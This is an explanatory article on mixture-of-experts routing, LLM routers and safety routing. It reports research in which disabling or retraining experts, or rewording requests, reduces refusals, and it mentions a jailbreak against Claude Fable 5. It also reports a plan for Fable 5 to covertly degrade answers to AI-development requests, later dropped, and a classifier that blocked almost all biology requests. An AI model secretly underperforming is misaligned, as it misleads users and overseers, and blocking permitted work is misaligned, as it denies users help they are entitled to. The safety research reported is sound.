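Without intervention, a gate tends to send most tokens to a few experts. For each token, training raises a chosen expert's score if giving that expert's output more weight would reduce the error, and lowers the score if it would increase the error. The prediction error gives no such signal for experts that didn't run, and those experts learn nothing from the token either. An expert that starts slightly ahead therefore gets more tokens, improves on them and scores higher still, while the rest of the layer's parameters go to waste. Uneven routing also slows the layer down, because developers usually spread the experts over many processors and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest one.

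Noam Shazeer and colleagues, who scaled up sparse expert layers for language models in 2017, dealt with this by adding penalties to the loss. One penalised uneven total gate weight across the experts, and another penalised uneven numbers of inputs. Google's Switch Transformer, which ran one expert per token, used a single penalty:

λN(f₁p̄₁ + … + f_N·p̄_N)

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens in a batch that went to expert i, p̄ᵢ is the average probability that the gate assigned to that expert, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one of four experts has 0.7 of the tokens and 0.7 of the probability, and the others have 0.1 of each. The penalty is then λ × 4 × 0.52, or 2.08λ. If every expert has 0.25 of each, the penalty falls to λ. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of busy experts, whether or not they suited the tokens they received.

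Balance can therefore work against specialisation. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, point out that forcing exactly equal loads may send some tokens to worse experts. They also cite evidence that enforcing balance within each small batch can keep experts from specialising by subject. If a batch is mostly legal text, a balance penalty pushes the router to spread that text across all the experts, so none of them specialises in law.

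DeepSeek's models make two changes that ease this conflict. Their layers include shared experts, which run for every token and can learn the processing common to all tokens, leaving the other experts freer to differ. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts and chooses six of 64 others. Since DeepSeek-V3, the company has also balanced loads mainly with a bias, a small adjustment, set during training, to the score the layer uses to choose each expert. Training lowers the bias of experts that have received too many tokens and raises it for those that have received too few. In the four-expert example, a bias of −0.2 on B and +0.3 on C would make C run instead of B, by 0.5 to 0.4. The layer still computes its weights from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run but not how much each chosen expert counts.

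Layers like these now make up most of the largest open models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or 5 percent, are active at a time. According to the news.at article *Mistral Large 4*, on the October 2026 release of the model's weights, four of its 128 experts run at each step, plus one shared expert. The active share of parameters is higher than four in 128, or 3 percent, because the shared expert and the parts of the network outside the expert layers run for every token. The six other open models in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* have between 3 and 6 percent of their parameters active. The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion.

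### Experts without opinions

An expert layer combines intermediate results rather than opinions about the answer, although its weighted sum resembles a linear pool. A 1991 expert took a sound as input and gave a probability for each vowel. An expert in Mixtral's tenth layer takes in 4,096 numbers and outputs 4,096 numbers, which can't be read as an answer until the 22 layers above have transformed them and mixed them with information from other tokens.

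An expert's effect also depends on what the other experts add. Suppose a unit in a later layer subtracts 1 from some number in the stream and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The number starts at zero, and two experts each add 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.2. With only one of the experts, the number is 0.6 and the unit outputs zero. Each expert therefore appears responsible for the whole output if we measure its effect by removing it from the pair, and for none of it if we measure its effect by adding it first. A linear pool avoids this ambiguity because each member adds the same amount to the pooled probability whatever the others predict.

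The last expert layer comes closest to pooling. After it, the network only rescales the vector and converts it into scores (logits) for the possible next tokens, so adding vectors there is nearly the same as averaging logits, which gives a logarithmic pool. But each opinion in that pool is one expert's output added to everything the network had computed before it, so the expert contributes only part of the opinion.

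The word "expert" also suggests more subject knowledge than these sub-networks usually have. Lovett and colleagues review what earlier researchers found inside trained models. The gates in OpenMoE, an open model, choose experts mostly by the token itself, regardless of context. Mixtral's gates group tokens by grammar and position, with little separation by topic. The experts in OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, specialise somewhat by subject area and vocabulary. In some experiments, models did about as well when researchers replaced the learned gate with random choice or with a fixed formula based on the token, like the one in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first expert layers.

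### How many routes there are

A layer that runs two of its eight experts has 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. Each layer selects its pair separately, so a token has 28 × 28 = 784 possible routes through two layers and 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, through Mixtral's 32 layers. Models with more and smaller experts have far more routes.

| Model | Expert layers | Experts chosen per layer | Possible sets per layer | Possible routes for one token |
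|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | 32 | 2 of 8 | 28 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 24 | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 16 | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 2 × 10¹⁵⁴ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 48 | 8 of 128 | 1.4 trillion | 3 × 10⁵⁸³ |

Almost none of these routes ever occur. After training, the same token in the same context normally takes the same route every time, and many combinations may not correspond to any text. But there are still too many possible routes to test one by one. A developer who runs 10,000 safety prompts through Mixtral tests only the routes those prompts produce, and a reworded prompt will usually produce others. This matters more if a change of route greatly changes the answer.

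### Better routes that go unused

Yoon and colleagues measured this directly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had the model solve problems from the hardest level of a standard mathematics test and kept solutions they had verified as correct. For each token in a solution, they replaced the eight experts chosen in one layer with a different eight, changed nothing else in the network, and recorded the probability the model then gave to the actual next token. They tried 32 alternative routes per token, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts, each requiring the same amount of computation as the original route.

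They sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes. For the last expert layer, the results were:

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Probability under the model's own route | Probability under the best route | How often the model's own route was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 ("confident") | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 ("ambiguous") | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
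| 0.5 or below ("fragile") | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

For most tokens, then, the choice of experts in this layer hardly matters, because nearly any set of high-scoring experts predicts the next token. It matters most for the fragile tokens, where the model's own route was almost never the best available.

The gap of 20 percentage points overstates what a better gate could achieve, because the best of the 33 routes would beat any particular one even if all were equally good on average and differed only by luck. The rankings are better evidence. The model's own route came first on 0.8 percent of fragile tokens, compared with 3 percent expected by chance, and was among the best ten on 36.7 percent, compared with 30 percent expected by chance. The gate's choice on hard tokens was about as good as a random draw from its own leading candidates. Yoon and colleagues add that some tokens in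 a correct solution may have been lucky guesses, and a route that makes a lucky guess more likely isn't necessarily a better route.

The other models tested had similar gaps on fragile tokens: 11.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B, 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 in OLMoE. In Qwen3, the gap was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and the middle layer (12.8), perhaps because later layers can still make up for a poor choice there. OLMoE's gate did somewhat better than the others, and its own route came first on 6.4 percent of fragile tokens.

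They attribute this to the same feature of training that makes gates collapse, which is that the prediction error depends only on the route that ran. Load balancing can make neglected experts run more often, but it uses totals over a batch, which don't indicate which experts would have predicted a particular token better. Once a gate has settled into a pattern, training refines that pattern without comparing it with the alternatives.

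To test whether the better routes were usable, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the gate of the last expert layer, roughly 0.001 percent of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 verified solutions. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS then solved slightly more problems from two sets of competition mathematics within a given number of attempts. They present these gains only as evidence that some errors come from the gate rather than the experts. In Qwen3, the share of fragile tokens fell from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, but the gap between the model's own route and the best one on those tokens stayed at about 20 points.

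### Whether refusals depend on a few experts

If a model's refusals came from a few of its experts, developers would know which parts to protect, and the model would probably answer any harmful request whose tokens weren't routed to those experts. Researchers have looked for such experts in several ways and reached different conclusions.

In a university course project, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded which experts Mixtral chose for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, or 256 in total. For each expert, he compared its average share of the layer's traffic on the two groups of prompts and treated a difference of less than five percentage points as negligible. By this standard, 216 experts were used about equally for both groups, 22 were used more for harmless prompts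 and 18 were used more for harmful ones. He chose the threshold after looking at the results, and with ten prompts in each group, some of the 40 larger differences may be due to the prompts' subjects rather than their harmfulness.

Siddiky also measured how strongly the model's prediction error on each prompt responded to small changes in the gate's numbers for each expert. This sensitivity was greatest in the final layers for both harmless and harmful prompts, and eight of the ten most sensitive experts were the same for both groups. Only 11 of the 256 experts showed a clear difference in sensitivity between harmless and harmful prompts.

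He then ran two experiments, each disabling five experts that one of the two measures had singled out. Refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14 in one experiment and from 34 to 22 in the other. The starting figures of 24 and 34 came from the same unmodified model, yet they differ by about as much as the effects he was looking for. The changes on individual prompts are more informative. In the first experiment, the model stopped refusing 18 prompts and started refusing 8 others, an imbalance that would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. In the second, it stopped refusing 15 and started refusing 3, which would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Siddiky didn't test disabling five experts at random, so the results don't show whether refusals fell because these experts matter for refusal or because removing any five might cause similar damage.

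Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison with more prompts, running 500 harmless and 500 harmful ones through each of five models. The ten experts used most for harmless prompts and the ten used most for harmful prompts had four to seven in common. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of use) to 1 (no overlap), the harmless and harmful prompts differed by 0.007 to 0.041. Harmful prompts relied on slightly fewer experts in all five models. But the two sets of prompts came from different collections, which differ in style as well as intent. In models whose gates respond to grammar and vocabulary, the difference in style could produce much of this effect.

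Their other main result is that how often harmful prompts use an expert is a poor guide to how much refusals depend on it. Disabling small sets of experts reduced refusals by at most 13 percent in Qwen1.5-MoE, 16 percent in Mixtral, 21 percent in Qwen3 and 28 percent in a DeepSeek model. In OLMoE, refusals fell by 74 percent, from 34 to 9 of 100 harmful prompts. Disabling random sets had less effect, so some experts do matter more than others. The Mixtral project lacked this control. The two papers also selected experts with opposite leanings, and Mixtral's refusals fell both times, which is hard to explain if all refusals come from one fixed group of experts.

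Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, reached a conclusion much closer to the idea of a few decisive experts. To make models safer, they compared plain harmful requests that the model refused with reworded versions that it answered. They labelled an expert "safety-critical" if it ran more often for the reworded requests than for the plain ones. They then alternated between training only these experts to refuse, with the gates held fixed, and training the gates to treat the reworded requests more like the plain ones. Before this training, OLMoE gave harmless responses to three types of rewording 47, 10 and 24 percent of the time. After training on all three types, it did so 100, 100 and 98 percent of the time.

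Ordinary safety training, which adjusts all the parameters together, did about as well on these tests. Liang and colleagues suspected that it worked partly by sending harmful requests to different experts, leaving the experts that had produced the harmful answers unchanged. They tested this by making each trained model follow the original model's routes while it read the request, then letting it answer normally. The share of harmless answers fell from nearly 100 percent to between 54 and 61 percent for models given ordinary training, but only to between 94 and 96 percent for models trained with their own method. Ordinary training lost between half and three quarters of its gain, depending on the type of rewording.

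This is good evidence that some of the safety gained in ordinary training lies in the gates. The test may overstate how much, because ordinary training changes experts and gates together, and experts that have adapted to new routes may work badly on old ones. The test also favors the competing method, which trained its experts on fixed routes. Where the safety lies still matters to anyone who modifies a model after safety training, because a change to the gates could undo refusals even if every expert stays the same. SafeMoE, a method for later fine-tuning, tries to prevent this by keeping the model's routes close to those of the original safe model.

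To show that they had found the right experts, Liang and colleagues reset the safety-critical experts to their original parameters in the OLMoE model that their method had made safe. The share of harmless responses fell from 100 to 31 percent. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92 percent, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The safety-critical experts were the only experts their method had changed, so resetting most of the random selection would have done nothing. In the opposite test, they copied the retrained experts into the original model and raised the share from 10 to 74 percent, so most of the improvement was in the experts and less of it in the gates. Both tests show where the safety added by training is located, but not which parts of the model produced the refusals it already gave before training.

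The number of experts involved is also larger than "a few". The method picked 128 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts for each batch of training requests, and between 234 and 265 different experts over the course of training. Retraining them on one type of rewording did little for the others. When training used only the type that scrambles the order of the text, harmless responses to that type rose to 100 percent, but for the other two types they went from 10 to 18 percent and from 24 to 20 percent. If refusals depended on one small group of experts, repairing it for one type should have helped more with the others.

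The papers disagree most clearly about where these experts are in the network. Siddiky and colleagues found that the experts whose removal most affected refusals were, on average, about two thirds of the way up. Liang and colleagues found that between 86 and 96 percent of the experts they selected were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers, and none were above the sixth.

Much of this comes from what the two studies measured. Sensitivity to the gate is high near the end of a network for any kind of prompt, since fewer layers remain to absorb a change, and Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics. Liang and colleagues compared two wordings of the same request, and early layers respond most directly to wording. Liang and colleagues' selection rule also favored early layers. Averaged over training, the difference in expert use between refused and successful requests was about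 equally large in all 16 layers. But it varied more from batch to batch in the early layers, so the method, which picked the most extreme values in each batch, usually picked experts there. These findings don't strongly support locating the refusal decision in either the early or the late experts.

Developers can make harmful behaviour easier to locate by deciding before training how to divide inputs among the experts. In the system built by Lovett and colleagues, each expert is an adapter, a small set of added parameters that modifies a complete language model. A fixed rule, used both in training and afterwards, assigns each prompt to adapters according to measured traits, such as how much it resembles an attempted jailbreak. Lovett and colleagues traced harmful answers to a single adapter. After they retrained only that adapter, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of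 harmful requests, fell from 51 to 2 percent. The base model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and about a tenth of the training examples contained unsafe answers, so the harm had an unusually clear source. Each adapter also produces complete answers, as the 1991 experts did, so developers can test it on its own.

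## Routers that send each request to one language model

A router is separate from the models it chooses among, so an operator can build it without retraining those models or having access to their parameters. The operator can also test each model on its own beforehand, which isn't possible with the experts inside Mixtral.

Most routers represent the request as an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. The rule that weighs quality against price can then be written as a score for each model:

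score = predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

Here λ is the amount of quality the operator will give up to save one cent. Feng and colleagues treat nearly all routers, including those that call several models in turn, as ways of pursuing this one objective. Suppose a router makes these predictions for a request:

| Model | Predicted quality | Predicted cost | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.20 |
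|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.84 | 5 cents | **0.79** | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 1 cent | 0.77 | **0.73** | 0.58 |
| Small | 0.62 | 0.1 cents | 0.619 | 0.615 | **0.60** |

The large model's quality is 0.06 higher than the medium one's, but it costs 4 cents more, so the router switches to the medium model once λ passes 0.06 ÷ 4 = 0.015. It switches to the small model at about 0.18. If the medium model's predicted quality were only 0.65, the router would not select it at any value of λ, because the small model would already score higher than both by the time the medium model overtook the large one.

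Routers also need to predict cost, because providers charge by the token and an answer's length isn't known in advance. In *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same prices per token, but the same questions cost $416 with GPT-5 and $769 with Gemini, presumably because Gemini wrote more.

The rule also favours models that the router overrates. If three models are equally good and the predictions contain random errors, the router will usually pick one whose quality it has overestimated. Predictions for a new model with a short test record have larger errors, so the router may pick it more often than its quality justifies.

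### What routers learn from

The simplest routers store benchmark requests with a record of which models solved each one. For a new request, the router finds perhaps the 20 most similar stored requests. If a small model solved 17 of them and a large model solved 18, their predicted qualities are 0.85 and 0.90. This method needs no training, and the operator can add a model by running it on the stored requests. But similar wording doesn't guarantee similar difficulty. "Integrate e^(x²)" looks almost the same as the school exercise "integrate e^x", but its answer can't be written in terms of elementary functions.

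Clustering routers apply the same idea to groups of requests. *Avengers*, one of the routers that Li and colleagues tested, sorts the stored requests into 64 clusters by similarity and records which model did best in each. It sends a new request to the best model for the nearest cluster. Averaging over a cluster reduces the effect of luck in individual results, but the router then treats every request in the cluster alike. If the medical cluster consists mostly of easy questions, the cheap model may do best there and then also receive the harder question about warfarin and ibuprofen.

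Classifiers learn a more flexible routing rule from requests labelled with the models that answered them correctly. They then estimate each model's chance of answering a new request correctly. Labelling takes a lot of compute because every model has to answer every training request, and some classifiers need retraining whenever the operator adds a model.

Logs from a working product are cheaper to collect, but they show only how well the chosen model answered each question. Suppose an old router sent 1,000 hard questions to the large model, which solved 60 percent, and 1,000 easy ones to the small model, which solved 90 percent. A classifier trained on these results without adjusting for difficulty would learn to prefer the small model. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that uses causal inference to correct for how the old router assigned the questions.

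Other routers learn from people's preferences. RouteLLM (2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its most efficient version used matrix factorisation, which gives each model and each request a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to get a score for that pairing. The difference between two models' scores gives the predicted probability that people will prefer one model's answer to the other's, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the votes. RouteLLM chose between one strong and one weak model, and used the strong one when its predicted chance of winning passed a threshold.

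Votes record which answer people preferred. Someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and doesn't know the combination is dangerous, may well prefer a short, reassuring yes to a long warning. A comparison also can't show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

Item response models come from educational testing, where they estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. The standard formula is

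probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the request's difficulty, and a (the discrimination) measures how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. Take two models with abilities of 2 and 1, and set a to 1. On a very easy request with a difficulty of −3, their chances of success are 99 and 98 percent. On a nearly hopeless one with a difficulty of 6, they are 2 and 1 percent. At a difficulty of 1.5, they are 62 and 38 percent. Money spent on the stronger model therefore does the most good on requests of middling difficulty, which a router that sends the hardest requests to the most expensive model will miss. A translation router called RouteLMT, which Moslem and Kelleher also describe, goes directly by how much the large model would improve on the small one.

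With only one ability per model, the formula gives the stronger model the better chance on every request, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at code but poor at law. Giving each model several abilities solves this but takes more data.

These design differences matter less than one might expect. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the embedding with counts of 128 regular expressions, which are simple text patterns. They had a language model write patterns for surface features such as punctuation, capital letters and formal notation, then trained a standard predictor on the counts. Across four benchmarks, their router picked a model that answered correctly 76.43 percent of the time, compared with 76.41 percent for the best of ten neural text encoders and 73.50 percent for always using the best single model. Encoders with 0.5 billion to 72 billion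 parameters did about equally well.

The pattern router still scored 75.62 percent after Lu and colleagues misspelled, reworded and restructured the requests, so it doesn't depend on exact phrasing. But the result still suggests that routers rely mostly on what kind of text a request is, so changing how a request looks may influence which model answers it.

### The best single model and the oracle

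Researchers compare a router with the best single model and with an oracle. The best single model is the one with the highest average score over all the test requests. The oracle is an imaginary router that picks, for each request, a model that answers it correctly whenever the pool contains one. Suppose that, out of five requests, model A solves the first three, B solves the third and fourth, and C solves the first and fourth. The best single model is A, which solves three, and the oracle solves four. A useful measure of a router is how much of the gap between these two scores it closes.

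Li and colleagues applied both yardsticks to two pools. One had 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, tested on 15 datasets, and the other had 13 large models from 2025, tested on 10 datasets. They trained the routers on 70 percent of the questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged over five random splits. They also worked out the score from using the best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight. The average percentages of correct answers were:

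| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The best routers closed 17 percent of the gap for the small models and 13 percent for the large ones. Using hindsight to pick one model per dataset would have closed 22 and 16 percent, more than any router tested. A real router doesn't have that hindsight and must also work out what kind of question it has received.

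Elaborate routers had no clear advantage. For the small models, the clustering router scored highest at 71.94 percent, just ahead of a trained router at 71.88 percent. That trained router had about 14 billion parameters, more than any of the models it chose among. Another trained router, RouterDC, got 61.3 percent, well below the best single model. In the large pool, RouteLLM reached 67.7 percent even though it chose between only two models. The clustering router could also match GPT-5, the best single model in that pool, for up to 32 percent less money. For many operators, that saving will matter more than a few points of accuracy.

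In relative terms, Li and colleagues' best routers improved on the best single model by 5.8 and 4.0 percent, less than the 14.6 percent that Feng and colleagues reported. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, and routing helps more when no single model is good at everything. Feng and colleagues also found that simpler routers overtook more complex ones under tighter cost limits.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to routers failing to pick the few models that can answer a hard question. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, the clustering router chose one of those models 24.6 percent of the time, compared with at most 15 percent for random choice.

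Some of this gap comes from lucky guesses, though, and no router could close that part. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions with four options each. If 20 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right on 99.7 percent of the questions, and the oracle would get credit for all of them. In the small pool, the best model on GPQA got 59 percent and the oracle got 97 percent. Some of those extra answers surely came from real differences in knowledge, but each model answered each question only once, so the data don't show how many were guesses.

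### How much a table of task types can do

Running every question twice gives a better idea of how much luck affects the scores. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models the same 294 questions twice, covering seven kinds of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Both runs used the same settings, with temperature set to zero, but 5.37 percent of the 4,116 scores still changed. Lee then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly both times.

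On this count, the best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274. Using one fixed model for each kind of task got 266, which closes 72 percent of the gap. Choosing separately for each language added two more. A better router could gain at most six more questions, five of which were coding problems.

Lee finally adopted a table that gave up a few correct answers to save money. It got 262 questions right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for Claude Opus 5 alone. Coding questions accounted for nearly all of the $3.33, and most of that went to one expensive model used for coding questions in Korean.

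The table's advantage is probably smaller on new questions. Lee chose the models using the same 294 questions on which he scored them. With 14 models and only 42 questions per kind of task, some models will have won by luck. Each kind of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect quirks of those datasets. Lee acknowledges both problems.

His title is also stronger than the two studies together support. In Li and colleagues' data, choosing the best model for each dataset leaves 78 percent of the gap for the small models and 84 percent for the large ones. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the studies. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best large model got 54.5 percent and the oracle 85.1 percent. Different models seem to have learned different facts, and identifying a request as a factual question doesn't help a router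 find the model that has learned the answer. Lee's questions left little room for such differences outside coding.

The studies agree that current routers perform about as well as a good table that assigns a model to each type of task. An earlier comparison of 21 routing methods by Lu and others, which Lee summarises, is consistent with this. The five best methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average, and the best one trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 points. Sellers of more sophisticated routers should have to show that their routers beat such a table by more than scores vary between identical runs.

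The best single model is a less reliable baseline than it sounds. Lee scored his data in ten reasonable ways, and five different models came first in at least one. Claude Opus 5 led the main count by a single question, but it got 249 questions right in one run and 252 in the other.

### Routers in products

OpenAI brought routing to a very large number of users when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, the router chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, whether it needs tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

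The first two signals depend on users noticing that something is wrong. A user who believes a confident wrong answer about warfarin has no reason to switch models or rate the answer poorly. Measured correctness can catch such errors only when OpenAI has some way to check the answer.

Smaller models take over when a user reaches a usage limit, so the model that answers depends on the user's account as well as the request. Someone who asks about warfarin after reaching the limit may get a weaker model than someone who asks the same question before reaching it.

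During GPT-5's launch, the router broke down for part of a day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made the model seem much less capable than it was. Users also objected to losing their choice of older models. Within about a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and added a menu for choosing the fast model, the reasoning model or automatic selection. In December 2025, it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model on its free and cheapest paid plans, so those users got the fast model unless they chose otherwise.

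Outside researchers can't easily score a router inside a chat product, but Li and colleagues were able to test a commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. Its automatic mode, which picks a model for each request, averaged 49.7 percent accuracy on the nine datasets where it had a score. GPT-5, one of the models available to it, averaged 65.6 percent on the same nine. Choosing at random from the researchers' own pool of 13 large models gave 55.0 percent. OpenRouter's choices cost $82, roughly a quarter less than GPT-5, which cost about $107.

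The comparison with random choice is a little unfair, because OpenRouter's pool included many small and older models that the researchers' pool did not. The result against GPT-5 is harder to explain this way. The benchmark questions are also mostly exam-like, and a commercial router may do better on the everyday requests its customers send.

Many everyday requests have no answer key, so *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a public website that scores routers by user preference. Several routers each recommend a model for the user's request, within a budget the user sets. The site shows answers from the two most recommended models without naming them, and the user picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both. Every router that recommended the winning model gets credit.

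This method captures differences in tone and detail that benchmarks ignore. But when only one router recommends an unusual model, its choice is rarely shown, so the router gets neither credit nor blame. According to Li and colleagues, routers have the most left to gain from finding the one model that can answer a hard question. This method will seldom reward them for doing so. Lai and colleagues do report how often each router's choices reach the comparison, so readers can at least see the problem.

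### Switching models between turns

In a conversation, the router has to choose a model for each new message. After the large model has explained why the father shouldn't take ibuprofen, the user may ask, "What about naproxen?" This short message looks easy, so a router that uses only the latest message could send it to the cheapest model, even though naproxen is the same type of drug and also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin.

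Giving the router the whole conversation doesn't fully solve this. In *MultiTurnRoute*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a long passage of code from an earlier turn can outweigh a new question about something else. Retrieving only the earlier turns that resemble the new message can also fail. In their example, a user who has been discussing COVID symptoms asks, "what should I eat?", which shares almost no words with the discussion it depends on. Their router keeps a running numerical summary of the conversation and learns how much weight to give it for each message.

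Switching models partway through a conversation can also cost more, even when the new model has lower prices. Providers often keep a model's processed version of the conversation so far, called a cache, and charge much less for reusing it. Xue and colleagues cite prices for Claude Sonnet of $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. Suppose a model with these prices, which also charges $15 per million output tokens, has cached a conversation of 20,000 tokens. The user writes 200 more tokens and the answer takes 500. Staying with this model costs 1.41 cents. Switching to a model that charges a third as much for input and output but has no cache of the conversation costs 2.27 cents, because it has to process all 20,200 input tokens at its full input price.

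The cheaper model may still be worth it if the conversation continues. It now has its own cache, so another turn of the same size would cost about 0.5 cents instead of 1.4, which recovers the loss immediately. Switching back and forth is expensive because each model has to process the turns it missed, and its cache may expire in the meantime. When Xue and colleagues had their router consider caches as well as the conversation, it matched the strongest model's quality for up to 20.3 percent less than the best competing router, in a test with five models on their own benchmark of real conversations.

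Switching models during a conversation can also make the answers less consistent. The new model receives the earlier replies as if it had written them, and it may repeat a mistake it wouldn't have made itself or contradict good advice without explaining why. Models with different safety training may also refuse different things, so a user could get help with a second step from a model that would have refused the first. Operators can avoid this for single requests by testing each model separately, but those tests may not catch problems that arise when different models answer in the same conversation.

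Testing every possible sequence of models is impractical, since five models and ten turns allow about 9.8 million sequences even if the user's messages stay the same. Recorded conversations don't help much, because each contains only the replies of whichever model was running at the time, and a different reply might have led the user to ask something else. Xue and colleagues therefore test routers in two ways. One replays recorded conversations and compares the routers' choices turn by turn. The other has a simulated user respond to the chosen models' answers, so an early choice can change later questions. The second method is closer to real use, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves.

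Reproducing a single bad answer is also difficult. An investigator needs to know which model wrote each turn, because the same prompt may go to a different model after a price change, a router update or a usage limit. Even with the same sequence of models, the answer may not recur, since Lee's scores changed in about one case in twenty when the model, question and settings stayed the same.

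## Sending risky or sensitive requests to a different model

A gate can also score requests for risk. The operator sets a threshold, and any request that scores above it goes to a different model. The score usually comes from a classifier, a smaller model trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The best model for a risky request depends on how the answer could cause harm. A careless answer could hurt a user in distress, so the operator wants the model that handles such conversations best. If a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, a good answer could help them do it, so the operator wants a model that is worse at virology. OpenAI has deployed the first kind of routing, and Anthropic has deployed the second.

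### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing its system in September 2025. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI considers better at handling them with care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, in a post that Willison (2025) republished.

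The router decides again for each message, so the switch is temporary. Suppose a user who has chosen GPT-4o asks for a dinner recipe, then mentions that she has barely eaten since her husband died, then asks another question about the recipe. The second message may go to the more careful model and the third back to GPT-4o. ChatGPT will tell her which model is active if she asks.

A false alarm does her fairly little harm, since the other model should be at least as capable, though it may be slower and she may dislike its tone. A miss leaves her with a model that OpenAI thinks is less suited to the conversation. Turley gave no figures for how often either happens.

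### Flagged requests in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic worried that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, so it added classifiers that sent flagged requests to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered offensive cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is training a competing model on another model's answers. Users saw a notice whenever a request was rerouted, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal.

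Anthropic planned to treat a fourth area differently. If a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building the systems for a large training run, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic would weaken the answer through methods such as modifying the prompt, without telling the user, according to the system card passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

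Critics objected especially to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes their worry that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model or use it for research in the public interest. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or Anthropic had weakened it. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category.

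Telling users when their answers are weakened also shows attackers which wordings set off the classifier. But it lets honest users reword a request, discount the answer or use another product. If the weakening is hidden, users whom the classifier flags by mistake lose those options.

Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic suspended access to the model after a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

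Anthropic made the biology classifier broad on purpose. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched with almost all biology requests blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Useful and dangerous biology are also hard to separate. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

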